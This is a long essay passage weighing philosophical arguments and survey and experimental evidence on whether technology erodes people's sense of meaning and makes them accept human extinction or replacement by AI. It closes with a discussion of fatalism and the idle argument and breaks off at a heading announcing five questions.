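Someone who turns on the television when he wakes, watches his phone on the train and watches a series when he gets home never has to be alone with his thoughts. John Danaher, summarizing the book on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, compares this to hypnosis, which lets through a narrow range of sensations and dulls everything else. Viewers willingly take part, because they enjoy watching even though they worry that screens are turning them into zombies.

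A fitness tracker occupies the mind much as Nietzsche thought routine work did. Its owner always has a number to raise, and concentrating on it may stop him from noticing how he feels. In *A Way out of Techno-limbo*, Miller compares this to a big cat pacing its cage.

The petty pleasures mostly come from judging others. On Kickstarter, where people ask strangers to fund their projects, anyone with a little spare money can feel like a rich patron choosing who deserves help. Gertz sees something crueller in the dating app Tinder. In a passage that Poulos quotes, he suggests that users enjoy the swiping itself, judging one stranger after another acceptable or not, and aren't necessarily trying to meet anybody.

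People who are unhappy with themselves can lose themselves in a crowd on a social network. Miller grants that a herd provides community, strength and security, but says that members give up their individuality and autonomy in exchange. Gertz likens the networks to a religion whose holiest texts are blank, because users have to write the content themselves. Unhappy users can also join in a collective rage, anonymously and with almost no effort. The rage is exciting enough to hide a duller unhappiness, and a large enough crowd can ruin a stranger's career.

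Many people would say that their running club or favourite series adds meaning to their lives. Gertz can agree, because he writes, in another passage Poulos quotes, that such activities may be meaningful and even make us happy, and still be nihilistic. By nihilism he means looking for a source of meaning outside our own lives, and so failing to live them. This makes his thesis compatible with a great deal of evidence that might seem to contradict it. For example, a survey could find that heavy users of Netflix and Fitbit were cheerful and full of purpose without refuting him.

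Gertz's discussion of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, is closer to the subject of replacement. Ma (2018), in *Nihilism and Technology*, quotes a phrase that describes the movement's appeal as freedom "from the burdens of living". Gertz asks whether people pursue a posthuman future out of a "nihilistic desire to be anything other than merely human". That may be true of some, but others fear death and want to live longer.

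### Whether this is nihilism

Danaher doubts that Gertz's critique is truly nihilistic, since Gertz plainly wants people to live in one way and not another. If the complaint is only that technology encourages people to accept a system of values passively, Danaher agrees, but he finds it less original. Other critics of technology, including the philosopher Shannon Vallor, have said similar things without drawing on Nietzsche.

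Scalambrino (2018), in *Reviewing Nolen Gertz's Nihilism and Technology*, objects that Gertz misreads Nietzsche. Gertz begins with the everyday sense of nihilism, which he sums up as "Who cares?" But Nietzsche called Christianity nihilistic, and Christians care intensely about many things. In Scalambrino's reading, Nietzsche's nihilist condemns the actual world by comparing it with a better one that doesn't exist. Scalambrino prefers to call the habits Gertz describes "decadence", and sees the five tactics as examples of what Nietzsche called slave mentality.

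He then argues that Gertz would be the nihilist here, because anyone who denounces the modern world for falling short of a moral standard is doing what Nietzsche's nihilist does. Nietzsche's alternative was *amor fati*, the love of one's fate, which might require us to love even a world full of screens.

The objection about Nietzsche seems fair, at least against "Who cares?", but Gertz could misread Nietzsche and still be right about Netflix. Miller says the book uses Nietzsche to guide the reader through the material, as Dante used Virgil, and doesn't aim to be scholarship about him.

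Under Scalambrino's stricter definition, a successionist who finds humans hopelessly flawed and longs for perfect minds that don't yet exist would count as a nihilist, even if he cared passionately about the future. The definition would also cover a doctor who compares the world with one that has no malaria, so we can't use it to explain what is wrong with successionism in particular.

Scalambrino also calls Gertz's warning that technology may dehumanise us an "empty threat" to anyone who denies that "human" is a natural category. On that view, there is no fixed human nature to lose. This reply is weak because people can lose things that aren't natural categories. For example, the sinking of Venice would be a loss even though "Venetian" isn't a natural category.

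Gertz thinks passive nihilism may eventually make people doubt whether technological progress is progress at all, and that this doubt could turn them into active nihilists who examine their values for themselves. Miller answers that passivity leads to more passivity, so people who have hypnotised themselves and joined a herd are the least likely to ask such questions.

### Danaher on automation and passivity

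Danaher himself once defended a similar view in "Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency". A moral agent is someone who can take responsibility for their actions, and a moral patient is someone whom others can help or harm. Everyone is both, but Danaher argued that automation tends to make people engage with the world more passively, and that this undermines several important human goods.

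Suppose a nurse used to decide which patient to see first, and now follows a list that software produces. Her patients may do better and nobody has wronged her, but she has less to decide. If software came to make many of her other decisions too, she might stop thinking that anything was up to her. She could still care about her patients and about humanity as much as ever, so her passivity would resemble fatalism more than nihilism.

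By 2019 Danaher had become more optimistic, "perhaps out of sheer contrariness", he says. He gives two reasons for worrying less about people retreating into virtual worlds. One is that nobody can wholly escape reality, because what happens to people in virtual places can be real, as when two friends fall out over a game. The other is that the worry should be about passivity. Watching television may be bad for someone who does nothing else, but Danaher thinks some games and virtual environments can help people develop skilled agency, including moral agency. For example, a teenager who leads thirty strangers through a difficult game has to plan, settle quarrels and keep promises.

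The example doesn't establish whether she would do these things any better at school or at work, which is an empirical question. But Danaher's distinction does mean that hours of screen time are a poor measure of what Gertz fears, because two people can spend the same number of hours on the same kind of device, one half-asleep in front of videos and the other composing a song.

### Losing faith in other people

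A more recent version of the thesis concerns trust. Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026) begins with people who think the planet would be better off without us, including a reader who wrote "I'm disgusted to be a human". It suggests that the same distaste now attracts people to transhumanism. To find out why, the interviewer spoke to Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who describes herself as pro-human but not against technology.

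Vallor said that digital technologies and social media have made the world more fragmented and alienating, and that people are busier, lonelier and less certain about the future. As a result, she said, we are "at a low point in our ability to place faith in our fellow humans". She thinks people should look for the causes, such as the breakdown of institutions and local networks of care, but that some instead treat contempt for humanity as enlightened and humanists as stuck in the past. She conceded to Vox that humanists have made real mistakes, such as denying that other animals have feelings, and that correcting those mistakes makes it tempting to go too far.

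On Vallor's account, technology doesn't make people stop caring. Someone who despises humanity has judged it, and probably feels strongly about it, so the explanation fits misanthropes better than people who are indifferent to extinction. It is also less certain than it sounds, because loneliness could just as well make people long for company, and people who have learned to distrust strangers online may still trust their neighbours. Vallor doesn't blame technology alone, either. If clubs and churches would have declined without it, much of the distrust might have appeared anyway.

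### The thesis as a chain of claims

To test whether technology makes people accept extinction, we need to separate three claims.

1. Technology lowers people's sense that their lives have meaning, or that they have any control over what happens.
2. People who lack that sense care less whether humanity survives.
3. So as technology spreads, more people come to accept extinction or replacement.

Most of the philosophers above argue only for something like the first claim. Gertz comes close to the second in an interview for Singularity University's *The Nihilism and Philosophy of Technology*, where he proposes that technology lets us stay comfortable and nihilistic while the world burns around us. But ignoring destruction is different from approving of it. He also thinks that people now look to technology to save them from climate change, according to the University of Twente's *UT philosophy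 professor Nolen Gertz to give talk on Nihilism and Technology*. That hope may be a fantasy, but the people who hold it still want to survive.

The way people accept extinction probably depends on what they have lost. Someone who finds no meaning in life may become indifferent to it, while someone who no longer feels able to act is more likely to be resigned to it. Distrust of other people or shame at being human could lead someone to endorse it, although a person whose shame came from comparing themselves with machines would presumably welcome replacement by machines rather than extinction with no successor.

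The effect described in the third claim can also be almost undetectable even if the first two claims are true. As an invented example, suppose that using technology one standard deviation more lowers a person's sense of meaning by 0.1 standard deviations, and that losing one standard deviation of meaning lowers concern for humanity's survival by 0.2. Through this route, using technology one standard deviation more would lower concern by the product, 0.02 standard deviations. If concern follows a bell curve and the least concerned 7% of people welcome extinction, their share would rise to about 7.3% if everyone's technology use rose by one standard deviation. Researchers would need to survey well over 100,000 people both before and after the rise to have a good chance of noticing. With effects of 0.3 and 0.4, the share would rise to nearly 9%, which is much easier to detect.

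Comparing heavy users with light users might miss part of the effect. A woman who has never joined a social network still loses her local choir if other people's online habits have emptied it. Heidegger's version is even harder to test this way, because he says that Enframing isn't a matter of machines, so a person could see the world as a stock of resources without owning a phone.

People who lose a sense of meaning might also turn to religion rather than nihilism. Blaze Media's *The question of the AI age* (2026), an opinion column, argues that technology is discrediting secular justifications for human existence, and that people at the frontier of AI are turning to churches and new cults. If so, religious reasons for thinking that humans matter could replace secular ones, and people's concern for humanity's survival might not fall.

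### The reverse hypothesis

People who already lack meaning may turn to technology. A widower may watch television until two in the morning because his evenings are empty, and they would be just as empty without television. Studies would then find that heavy users feel less meaning in life, even if technology had done them no harm.

Gertz partly agrees. ADAPT Centre's *Is Technology Helping us Avoid Reality?* reports a lecture in which he argued that a nihilistic tendency guides innovation, with technologies getting ever better at helping us avoid things. He writes in his book that technology progresses because "we do not want the reality in which we find ourselves". In *ChatGPT*, an essay on loneliness and chatbots, he allows that people may confide in a machine because, like a cat or a baby, it won't judge them. In all these cases the unhappiness comes before the technology. But he also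 said in the lecture that more leisure has tended to produce more nihilism, so he seems to believe that people use technology to escape their emptiness and that the escape makes it worse.

A circle of this kind can level off. Suppose losing one unit of meaning makes people use 0.3 units more technology, and each extra unit of technology takes away 0.2 units of meaning. The first round adds a loss of 0.06, the second adds 0.0036, and the total loss settles at about 1.06. The original loss would then be far larger than the loss technology added. The total would keep growing without limit only if the two effects multiplied to one or more.

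Researchers could distinguish the two directions of causation by following the same people for several years to see whether a loss of meaning usually comes before or after an increase in technology use. Better still, they could randomly assign people to give up a technology for a few months. If Gertz's critique is right, those people should find their lives harder to avoid and eventually more worth living. If only the reverse hypothesis is true, they will probably find another way to avoid their thoughts, as people evidently did in the days of Nietzsche's priests.

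## Evidence on technology, meaning and concern for human survival

Many researchers have studied whether phones and social media make people unhappy. Fewer have studied whether technology makes life feel meaningless. Hardly anyone has studied whether people who find life meaningless care less about humanity's survival, though this question matters most to the claim that technology makes people more accepting of extinction.

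### Teenagers who find life meaningless

The longest record comes from Monitoring the Future, a survey of American teenagers that began in 1975. According to *The Monitoring the Future Project After Thirty-Two Years* (Bachman, Johnston and colleagues, 2022), about 17,000 high school seniors in some 130 schools take part each year. Some are asked to rate the statement "Life often seems meaningless" on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". It appears in two of the questionnaire's six versions, according to the question guide *Monitoring the Future, 12th Graders*, so perhaps a third of the seniors see it. If 5,700 of them answer and a fifth agree, the margin of error is about one percentage point, or somewhat more because students at the same school resemble one another. A change of several points would be hard to explain by chance.

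The psychologist Jean Twenge argued in a 2017 *Atlantic* article that teenagers' emotional lives changed abruptly around 2012, and that their phones were making them seriously unhappy. Livingston (2017), in *Smartphones and Teen Existential Angst*, went to the seniors' answers to check. He found no dramatic change in how many called life meaningless. Agreement that "it feels good to be alive" slipped slowly between 2012 and 2015, but ended close to where it had been before smartphones existed. (The percentages he gives for that second question add up to only 89, so the shape of his graphs is a better guide than the individual numbers.)

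Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who blames smartphones for a sharp decline in teenagers' mental health, reads the same survey differently. *Anxious Generation Figures*, the charts from his book *The Anxious Generation*, includes one showing the share of seniors who agreed or mostly agreed that life often feels meaningless. The chart runs to the late 2010s, and Haidt treats the trend as part of a general worsening in that decade. He and Livingston could both be right. Livingston was looking for an abrupt change in 2012, and his data stopped around 2015, when a gradual rise would barely have begun. The vertical axis of Haidt's chart ends at 25%, so even in the worst year at least three-quarters of seniors did not agree.

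Neither graph shows what caused a change. The seniors of 2018 were different people from the seniors of 2008, and much besides their phones had changed in between. An older series also shows a decline that began before smartphones. Education Next's *More and More, School Just Isn't 'Meaningful'* reports that 40.2% of students found school meaningful often or almost always in 1983, 36.2% in 2001 and 31% in 2008, a year after the first iPhone went on sale. The decline sped up from about 0.2 percentage points a year before 2001 to about 0.7 afterward, which might fit the article's suggestion that digital tools had extended teenagers' social lives to every hour of the day. But something else must explain the decline before 2001, and students who are bored at school may find plenty of meaning outside it.

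Some figures have recently improved. Child Mind Institute (2025) notes that reports of major depressive episodes and suicide attempts among people aged 12 to 25 have fallen since 2021. Archbridge Institute asked Americans whether they have the power to live a meaningful life, and the share who agreed rose from 63% in 2021 to 69% in 2022. Among adults under 25, it rose from 39% to 63%. People kept their phones during that year, so the end of pandemic restrictions is a more likely reason for the rise, though a small sample of young adults may have exaggerated the change in their age group. Phones could still cause harm that builds up over ten years, since a recovery from lockdown could easily mask it. But the figures show that people's sense of meaning can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to how much technology they own.

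Single surveys, which newspapers quote most often, are even less helpful. *Everyone is searching for it*, a study of Chinese adolescents, cites a Harvard survey in which 58% of American young adults said their lives lacked meaning or purpose. *Many Gen Zers Missing Sense of Meaning or Purpose in Life* (Senseman, 2026) reports that 45% lacked one or the other in a December 2025 Gallup survey of more than 2,400 people born between 1997 and 2012. The lower figure isn't evidence of an improvement, because the surveys asked different questions of different age groups.

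In the Gallup survey, adults were nearly twice as likely as pupils still at school to say that their lives had little or no meaning (39% against 22%), although the pupils have lived with smartphones from a younger age. Leaving school brings rent, job applications and the loss of a ready-made group of friends, and any of these could matter more than a phone. The gap was wider between people who thought they made a difference to others and those who didn't. Of those who strongly agreed that they did, 93% found their lives meaningful, compared with 22% of those who disagreed. This too is a correlation, and depressed people may underrate how much they help others.

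### Giving up social media

Experiments avoid most of these problems, because the researchers decide who stops using the technology. In the largest, Allcott, Stroud, Tucker and their co-authors (2025) paid a total of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 American presidential election. A randomly chosen group stayed off for six weeks and the control group for only the first week, so the two groups differed by five weeks of use. Everyone reported how happy, depressed and anxious they felt, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

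| Who stayed away | Improvement in mood, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Facebook users | 0.060 |
| Instagram users | 0.041 |
| Women aged 18–24 on Instagram | 0.111 |

The figure for young women comes from Business Today (2026). All three effects are small. If mood follows a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group in the Facebook study, the person who stayed away would be in the better mood about 51.7% of the time, against 50% if quitting did nothing. According to Reason (2025), the Instagram result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons the researchers made. The result for young women deserves particular caution because it came from an exploratory search through subgroups, and searching through enough subgroups will usually turn up one with a large effect.

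The Facebook result supports a narrow causal claim. Business Today reports that people who quit moved to other apps and didn't spend less time on their screens, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of using less technology overall. The timing may have exaggerated the benefit of quitting, since the weeks before a bitter election are an unusually good time to be away from political arguments. But the experiment may also have understated the benefit, because five weeks is short and most of the participants' friends were presumably still online.

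The choice of outcome is a more serious problem for the claim about nihilism, because happiness and anxiety scores don't measure whether people find what they do meaningful. A woman who spends a month nursing her dying father will probably score badly on both, but she may be surer than ever that what she is doing matters. Gertz also accepts that nihilistic habits can make people happy, so a happiness index can't test his thesis.

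### Robots and chatbots at work

Studies of work come closer to measuring meaning itself. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (2024), by Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev, used survey answers collected between 2005 and 2021 from workers in 14 industries and 20 European countries. It estimated that when an industry doubles its use of robots, its workers find their work about 0.9% less meaningful and feel about 1% less autonomy. Their sense of competence did not fall, and working with computers helped people keep some independence in industries that were adopting robots. The study used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of robots from other changes in an industry. This makes a causal effect more plausible than a simple comparison would, though the study was not a randomized experiment.

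A loss of 0.9% is hard to notice, but the number of robots in an industry can double several times. After three doublings, the industry would have eight times as many robots, and if each doubling had the same effect, its workers would find their jobs about 2.7% less meaningful. Even that would be a small change in one part of life, and people who think their jobs are pointless can still find meaning elsewhere, such as in their families.

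Generative AI may affect office workers in a similar way. Suqing Wu and colleagues ran four online experiments with more than 3,500 people for *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025). Participants did a short piece of professional work, such as drafting an email or thinking up product ideas, either with a chatbot or alone, and then did a different task alone. The chatbot improved the first piece of work, but people who had used it felt less motivated and more bored during the second task, and also more in control. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that using the chatbot changed how they felt about the next task. Motivation fell while the sense of control rose, so motivation, control and meaning should not be treated as one thing that technology either raises or lowers. Feeling more bored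 but more in control is not clearly a move towards nihilism, and it is certainly not a move towards fatalism.

There is modest evidence that some technologies make some people slightly less happy or slightly less attached to their work. No experiment has shown that technology makes people think life as a whole is meaningless.

### How psychologists measure nihilism

Until recently, psychologists had no good way to ask that question. They had questionnaires about whether people find their own lives meaningful, but someone can find her own life empty and still think other people's lives matter. In *The Existential Nihilism Scale (ENS)*, Forsythe (2021) instead set out to measure the belief that existence itself has no meaning and that nothing anyone does can change this. In the terms used here, that belief is a kind of metaphysical nihilism.

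He began with 20 statements and kept eight, including "Existence is meaningless" and "There is no point to life". People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their score is the average. He dropped "Everything I do will always be fundamentally meaningless" because it is about one person's life, and another statement because it contained the word "hope" and might measure hopelessness instead of nihilism.

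Forsythe tested the scale on 329 undergraduates at York University in Toronto and on 307 North Americans he recruited online. Most people in both samples rejected nihilism, with typical answers between "disagree" and "slightly disagree". The eight statements hung together very well, so people who agreed with one tended to agree with the others. These are the correlations with nihilism among the students:

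| Measure | Correlation with nihilism |
|---|---|
| Finds own life meaningful | −0.50 |
| Is searching for meaning | −0.14 |
| Satisfied with life | −0.38 |
| Depression | 0.37 |
| Positive emotions | −0.36 |
| Negative emotions | 0.26 |

The first correlation means that nihilism and a lack of personal meaning share about a quarter of their variation, so many people must have one without the other. When Forsythe analysed the questions about nihilism and personal meaning together, the two sets separated cleanly. A study that measures only whether people find their own lives meaningful therefore can't show how many of them are nihilists.

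Agreeing with any of the scale's eight statements raises a person's score. As in Schönegger's survey, people who agree with everything could therefore inflate the correlation with depression. They would weaken the correlation with personal meaning, since they would also agree with "I understand my life's meaning". Forsythe made this problem worse by removing the three positive statements from the original 20, such as "The world can be a meaningful place", which people had answered in a different pattern from the rest.

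Kyron, Page and colleagues, in *Beyond meaning in life*, have since studied 775 university students at three points in time and found that existential nihilism predicted suicidal thoughts. This design is better than a single survey, and the result is a good reason to take the belief seriously. But the study concerns how people feel about their own lives, and someone in despair about himself may still want very much for others to live.

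### From nihilism to views about extinction

No published study appears to have given people the Existential Nihilism Scale, or any other measure of meaning in life, and also asked them how bad human extinction would be. The idea that people who lose a sense of meaning stop caring about humanity's survival is untested.

The closest studies do not directly test whether people's sense of meaning is related to their concern for human survival. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues, also described in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, included 2,147 people but were not about meaning. Schubert and his colleagues found that people who expected a worse future thought extinction less bad, but a person can expect a poor future and still find deep meaning in struggling through it. Schönegger linked antinatalism to depression, and Forsythe linked depression to nihilism, but those two results are compatible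 with a correlation between antinatalism and nihilism anywhere from −0.58 to 0.98.

Research on the nuclear threat gives a better idea of what such a study might find. In the 1980s, Diamond and Bachman used Monitoring the Future to study how high school seniors felt about nuclear war. They separated two attitudes that others had lumped together as "nuclear anxiety". Powell explains that students high in "nuclear concern" often worried about nuclear war, while those high in "nuclear despair" thought that annihilation was likely and that the human race probably wouldn't survive.

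*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports that despair and concern about nuclear war were, surprisingly, almost uncorrelated. Concern was associated with an interest in government and a belief that one can influence politics. Despair was associated with low self-esteem, political alienation and signs of poor mental health. Teenagers who were doing badly were therefore more likely to expect the end of the world, roughly as a theory linking personal emptiness to bleak views of humanity would predict. But if despair had also made them stop caring, they should have worried noticeably less than other students, and the very low correlation suggests that they didn't. This inference is not conclusive, because someone can rarely worry about nuclear war and still be certain it would be a catastrophe.

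People can also feel quite differently about their own lives and about humanity. In a survey reported by Fortune (2024), 82% of Americans were hopeful about their own future and 74% about their community's, but only 44% expected humanity to make progress on its major challenges. So at least 38% were hopeful for themselves without expecting such progress. Personal hope was much more common among people in good mental health (90%) than among everyone else (49%). If pessimism about humanity is this common among people who are hopeful about their own future, a lack of personal meaning can't be its main cause.

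Expecting extinction might also make people nihilistic, rather than the other way around. One statement on Forsythe's scale is "Nothing can be done to give life real, lasting significance". A person convinced that AI will soon kill everyone has an obvious reason to agree, because nothing he builds or teaches will last. In a survey, he would appear as a nihilist who expects extinction, although his expectation came first and he might be horrified by it. Scheffler's asteroid thought experiment leads to the same prediction.

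A first test would need only about 800 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, and the questions would take a few minutes. Researchers would need to ask people how bad extinction would be as well as how likely it is, to distinguish those who expect it and dread it from those who expect it and don't mind.

### Whether concern has declined over time

No one seems to have asked comparable groups of people, year after year, how bad human extinction would be. The American surveys that seem to show a decline in concern did not offer the same answer choices.

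The nuclear questions in Monitoring the Future are probably the closest thing to a repeated survey. *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* followed the answers as awareness of the threat grew. Young people tended to retreat to the view that nuclear war wasn't an imminent problem, rather than become fatalistic. This belief is comfortable and needs no change of values, since anyone can think extinction terrible and still think the problem can wait. People may well be treating AI the same way, and a survey that offered only "preventable" and "inevitable" as answers would miss this view.

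The *Monitoring the Future* survey is still running, and Miech, Johnston and colleagues (2025) released the 2024 responses from high school seniors in October 2025. If some students received both questions, researchers could use the decades of data to test whether seniors who call life meaningless are also more likely to doubt that humanity will survive. This would measure whether students expect human extinction, not whether they accept it.

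Without consistent data on attitudes over time, writers have pointed to other signs that people are losing interest in humanity's future, most often the falling birth rate. American women were having about 3.7 children each in the late 1950s and about 1.7 by the mid-1970s, before most homes had a screen more advanced than a television. The contraceptive pill, longer education and paid work for women explain much of that fall without any loss of faith in humanity. Possible causes of the more recent decline include housing prices and later marriage. Phones may also contribute, for instance if people who stay at home with them meet fewer partners, but that would reflect loneliness rather than a change in values. Hardly anyone has a baby to keep the species going, so having one child or none doesn't reveal a person's view of extinction.

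Online antinatalist communities at least consist of people with a relevant opinion. Forsythe writes that existential nihilism flourishes on Reddit, Instagram, TikTok and similar sites. But the internet brings scattered people together whether or not their numbers have grown. Suppose one adult in 10,000 has always thought that having children is wrong. A town with 20,000 adults would have two of them, who would probably never meet, while a website with a billion adult users could bring together 100,000. Membership counts also include people who joined to argue or out of curiosity, and people who changed their minds but never left. Organised groups are also older than these sites. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which asks people to stop having children, was active by 1991.

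The third sign is the category "nihilistic violent extremism", which the FBI began to use in 2025 for people who commit crimes out of hatred for society and a wish to see it collapse. A new category can produce a rising count without any change in behavior, for example if agents move 200 existing cases into it from older headings. Publicity may then lead police to look for similar cases and find more. There may also be a real increase, since online groups can draw in isolated teenagers who want status among their members. But that increase would involve a tiny number of violent people, and hating society is not the same as believing that nothing matters. It is closer to the need for chaos, which has little to do with wanting every human being to die.

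*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes an invented scenario in which people commit atrocities in computer simulations for fun, talk about destroying humanity becomes normal, and sincere wishes for it become "increasingly common". Some people in the scenario want revenge for genocide or environmental damage, while others want to end suffering, want a fresh start for AI, or want to feel powerful. These motives are plausible, but the scenario is one of several written to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman don't claim to have measured anything, so the scenario isn't evidence of a trend. They deliberately leave out falling birth rates because they are concerned with futures in which people are killed.

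### Other possible causes

Even if a good survey found that people were losing their sense of meaning or their concern for humanity, technology would be only one of several possible explanations.

Money is an obvious possible cause of young people's distress. Young Americans in the Harvard survey blamed financial worries most often (56%), followed by pressure to achieve (51%) and a sense that the world was unravelling (45%). Haidt replies to economic explanations with a graph showing that adult unemployment fell steadily through the 2010s while teenage depression rose. This is a fair argument against unemployment as the cause, but a weaker one against economic insecurity in general, because a 20-year-old can have a job and no prospect of ever owning a home.

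The decline of religion could matter as much. Making Caring Common's *On Edge*, the report on the Harvard survey, says religious communities have practices that create meaning and purpose and relieve loneliness, and recommends that secular institutions develop similar ones. It takes no position on whether young people should become more religious. Someone who stops attending church may lose both a weekly gathering and the belief that human beings have a special place in creation. Only the belief bears directly on extinction, so secularisation might lower concern for humanity even in people whose lives feel full.

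It is unclear whether depression causes nihilism, results from it or is the same thing under another name. The economist David Blanchflower told Scientific American that 7% of Americans surveyed between 2020 and 2022 had had 30 bad mental health days in the past month, and that this share nearly doubled from 1993 to 2023. It rose fastest among the young, and he estimates that 11% of young women are in despair. Depression may make a person find life meaningless, spend hours on her phone and take a dark view of humanity. These three would then be correlated in surveys even though none caused the others.

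A quarter of Americans think it at least somewhat likely that climate change will cause human extinction, according to YouGov, though few expect it to do them great harm personally. Fear of extinction might lead to resignation or to activism. Avery Goods, a political scientist, found that Americans with an "apocalyptic mindset" were less motivated to vote and less likely to take part in other political activities. Billet's survey found that people who expected humans to end the world soon were more willing to support extreme measures against global risks. The two results are compatible if such people think that only drastic action would help and that elections won't produce it. Both are correlations, and people who already felt shut out of politics may be more likely to believe that society is doomed.

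Politics affects these measures, which makes trends hard to interpret. Gallup found that Americans' optimism about their own lives was at a record low in 2025. But it changed very differently among Democrats than among Republicans and independents, and Gallup thinks the change of president contributed. Haidt's *Why the Mental Health of Liberal Girls Sank First and Fastest* draws on research showing that depression among American teenagers rose by different amounts depending on their sex and politics. Conservative boys had phones too, so owning one can't be the whole explanation, though how people use them might be.

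Researchers usually adjust statistically for other possible causes so that they don't attribute the effects of those causes to technology. Here, adjusting can also remove part of the effect they are looking for. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program suggests that political polarisation has harmed young people's wellbeing and that social media has probably made polarisation worse. If so, a study that compared only people living amid equal polarisation would miss the harm that social media did by increasing polarisation. Adjusting for loneliness can hide harm in the same way.

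The reverse hypothesis, that emptiness leads to heavy use, also has some support. *The effect of adolescents' perceived social support types on sense of meaning* cites research linking a lack of meaning to dependence on mobile phones. In *The Meaning of Your Life*, Arthur Brooks takes the same view as Gertz, that heavy use and emptiness each contribute to the other. He compares hours of scrolling to heavy drinking.

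### A study that could settle the question

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years, repeatedly measure their technology use, sense of meaning and views on extinction, and randomly assign some of them to change their technology use. Nobody has done this, although the individual methods are familiar.

The measurements would need more care than usual. Phones can record what people do on them, which is more reliable than memory and distinguishes composing a song from watching unboxing videos. Participants would answer questions about their own lives as well as Forsythe's eight, with some positively worded statements put back in to identify people who agree with everything. They would also say how good or bad each of at least three outcomes would be, and whether anyone could prevent it: a gradual end because people stop having children,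 a catastrophe that kills everyone, and replacement by AI.

In the experiment, one group would carry on as normal and another would give up social media and short videos for six months. The researchers would also have to track all other screen use, because participants might switch to other apps, as they did in the Facebook study. It would be better to assign whole schools or workplaces to each group, so that people who quit have friends who have quit too.

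This would test whether technology affects meaning, but it would not isolate the effect of meaning on concern for humanity. Giving up social media might also change how much people sleep, how angry they are and how well they think of strangers, and any of these could alter their views on extinction. A third group could therefore keep their phones and spend an afternoon a week helping other people, which is one of the best predictors of meaning in the Gallup survey. If their lives came to feel more meaningful but their views on extinction stayed the same, that would cast doubt on the connection between the two. If their concern for humanity rose, the researchers would still have to check whether participants cared more because life felt more meaningful or because they had met people they liked.

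The main obstacle is sample size. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on meaning, the study would need about 1,600 people in each group. If the effect on concern for humanity were only 0.02 standard deviations, as in the earlier invented example, the study would need about 39,000 people per group, or about 20,000 if their earlier answers predicted their later ones well. Assigning whole schools to groups, rather than individuals, would raise these numbers. A study of a few thousand people could therefore test the two steps one at a time, but would probably miss a small effect of technology on views about extinction.

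It would also provide little evidence about committed successionists. If one person in 100 favours replacement by AI, a study of 5,000 people would include about 50 of them, spread over three groups. Six months may also be too short to undo any effects of carrying a phone since the age of ten. If giving up the phone made no difference to people who had done so, the researchers could conclude that quitting doesn't restore a sense of meaning within six months, but not that growing up with a phone hadn't reduced it.

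## How to tell a considered position from fatalism

Someone who believes that AI will replace humanity whatever anyone does may see no point in trying to prevent it. Ancient philosophers called this kind of reasoning the idle argument, because anyone who followed it consistently would do nothing all their life. In *de Fato* (44 BC), Cicero gives the example of a sick person wondering whether to call a doctor.

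1. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to recover.
2. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
4. So calling a doctor is pointless.

Cicero notes that the argument works just as well without fate, as long as the sentence "you will recover" has always been either true or false.

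Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He replied that you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor. Even if you are going to recover, it doesn't follow that you would have recovered without the doctor. Similarly, Laius could not father Oedipus without sleeping with his wife, and the wrestler Milo could not compete at Olympia without an opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chrysippus' reply as exactly right, but adds that philosophers still find it hard to say where some versions of the argument go wrong.

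Replacement by AI resembles Milo's match, because AI can't replace anyone unless people build it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe will kill everyone this century, and that a large effort would cut the risk to 9%. With eight billion people alive, the effort would save 80 million lives on average. In 100 such worlds, humanity would survive without the effort in 90, die out despite it in nine, and survive because of it in one. A fatalist could truthfully say that the effort would probably change nothing, but it would still be worth as much as saving 80 million people for certain, at least if we count only lives.

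Cutting the risk from 95% to 94% would save just as many expected lives, even though the forecast sounds hopeless. Reducing the risk by even one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives. But nobody could measure a reduction that small, and a person who preferred to spend the money on malaria would not be a fatalist.

### When acceptance is reasonable

Some things are unavoidable, and fighting them can waste the time that remains. A dying man may reasonably refuse another painful treatment and spend the week with his sister. The Stoics compared people to a dog tied to a moving cart, which can trot along or be dragged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, the Stoic Chrysippus thought that many outcomes depend on our choices, so he probably didn't mean that our choices make no difference.

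Being certain that something will happen also doesn't settle how we should feel about it. In *Fatalism*, Conee observes that we try to resign ourselves to a fated event if it looks bad and are glad of it if it looks good. Proof that AI will replace humanity would therefore be a reason to stop resisting, but not a reason to think replacement is good.

To show that an outcome is unavoidable, we would need evidence that it would happen even if people made a serious effort to prevent it. One person's inability to stop it isn't enough, because a government or a group of governments might succeed. It also isn't enough that the outcome will happen eventually. Everyone dies, but a thirty-year-old woman with pneumonia still has good reason to take antibiotics.

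The best evidence that AI development can't be restrained would be a series of well-funded attempts at inspection, limits on computing power and international agreement, all of which failed for reasons that nobody could fix. A lack of attempts would prove little, since people who think a treaty is hopeless don't negotiate one. There is some evidence that rivals can hold back. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though each had military reasons to continue. A nuclear explosion is easier to detect than the training of an AI model, so an AI treaty might still fail.

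### Five questions to ask

A fatalist and a person with a considered view may both call replacement "acceptable". Five questions can help to tell them apart.

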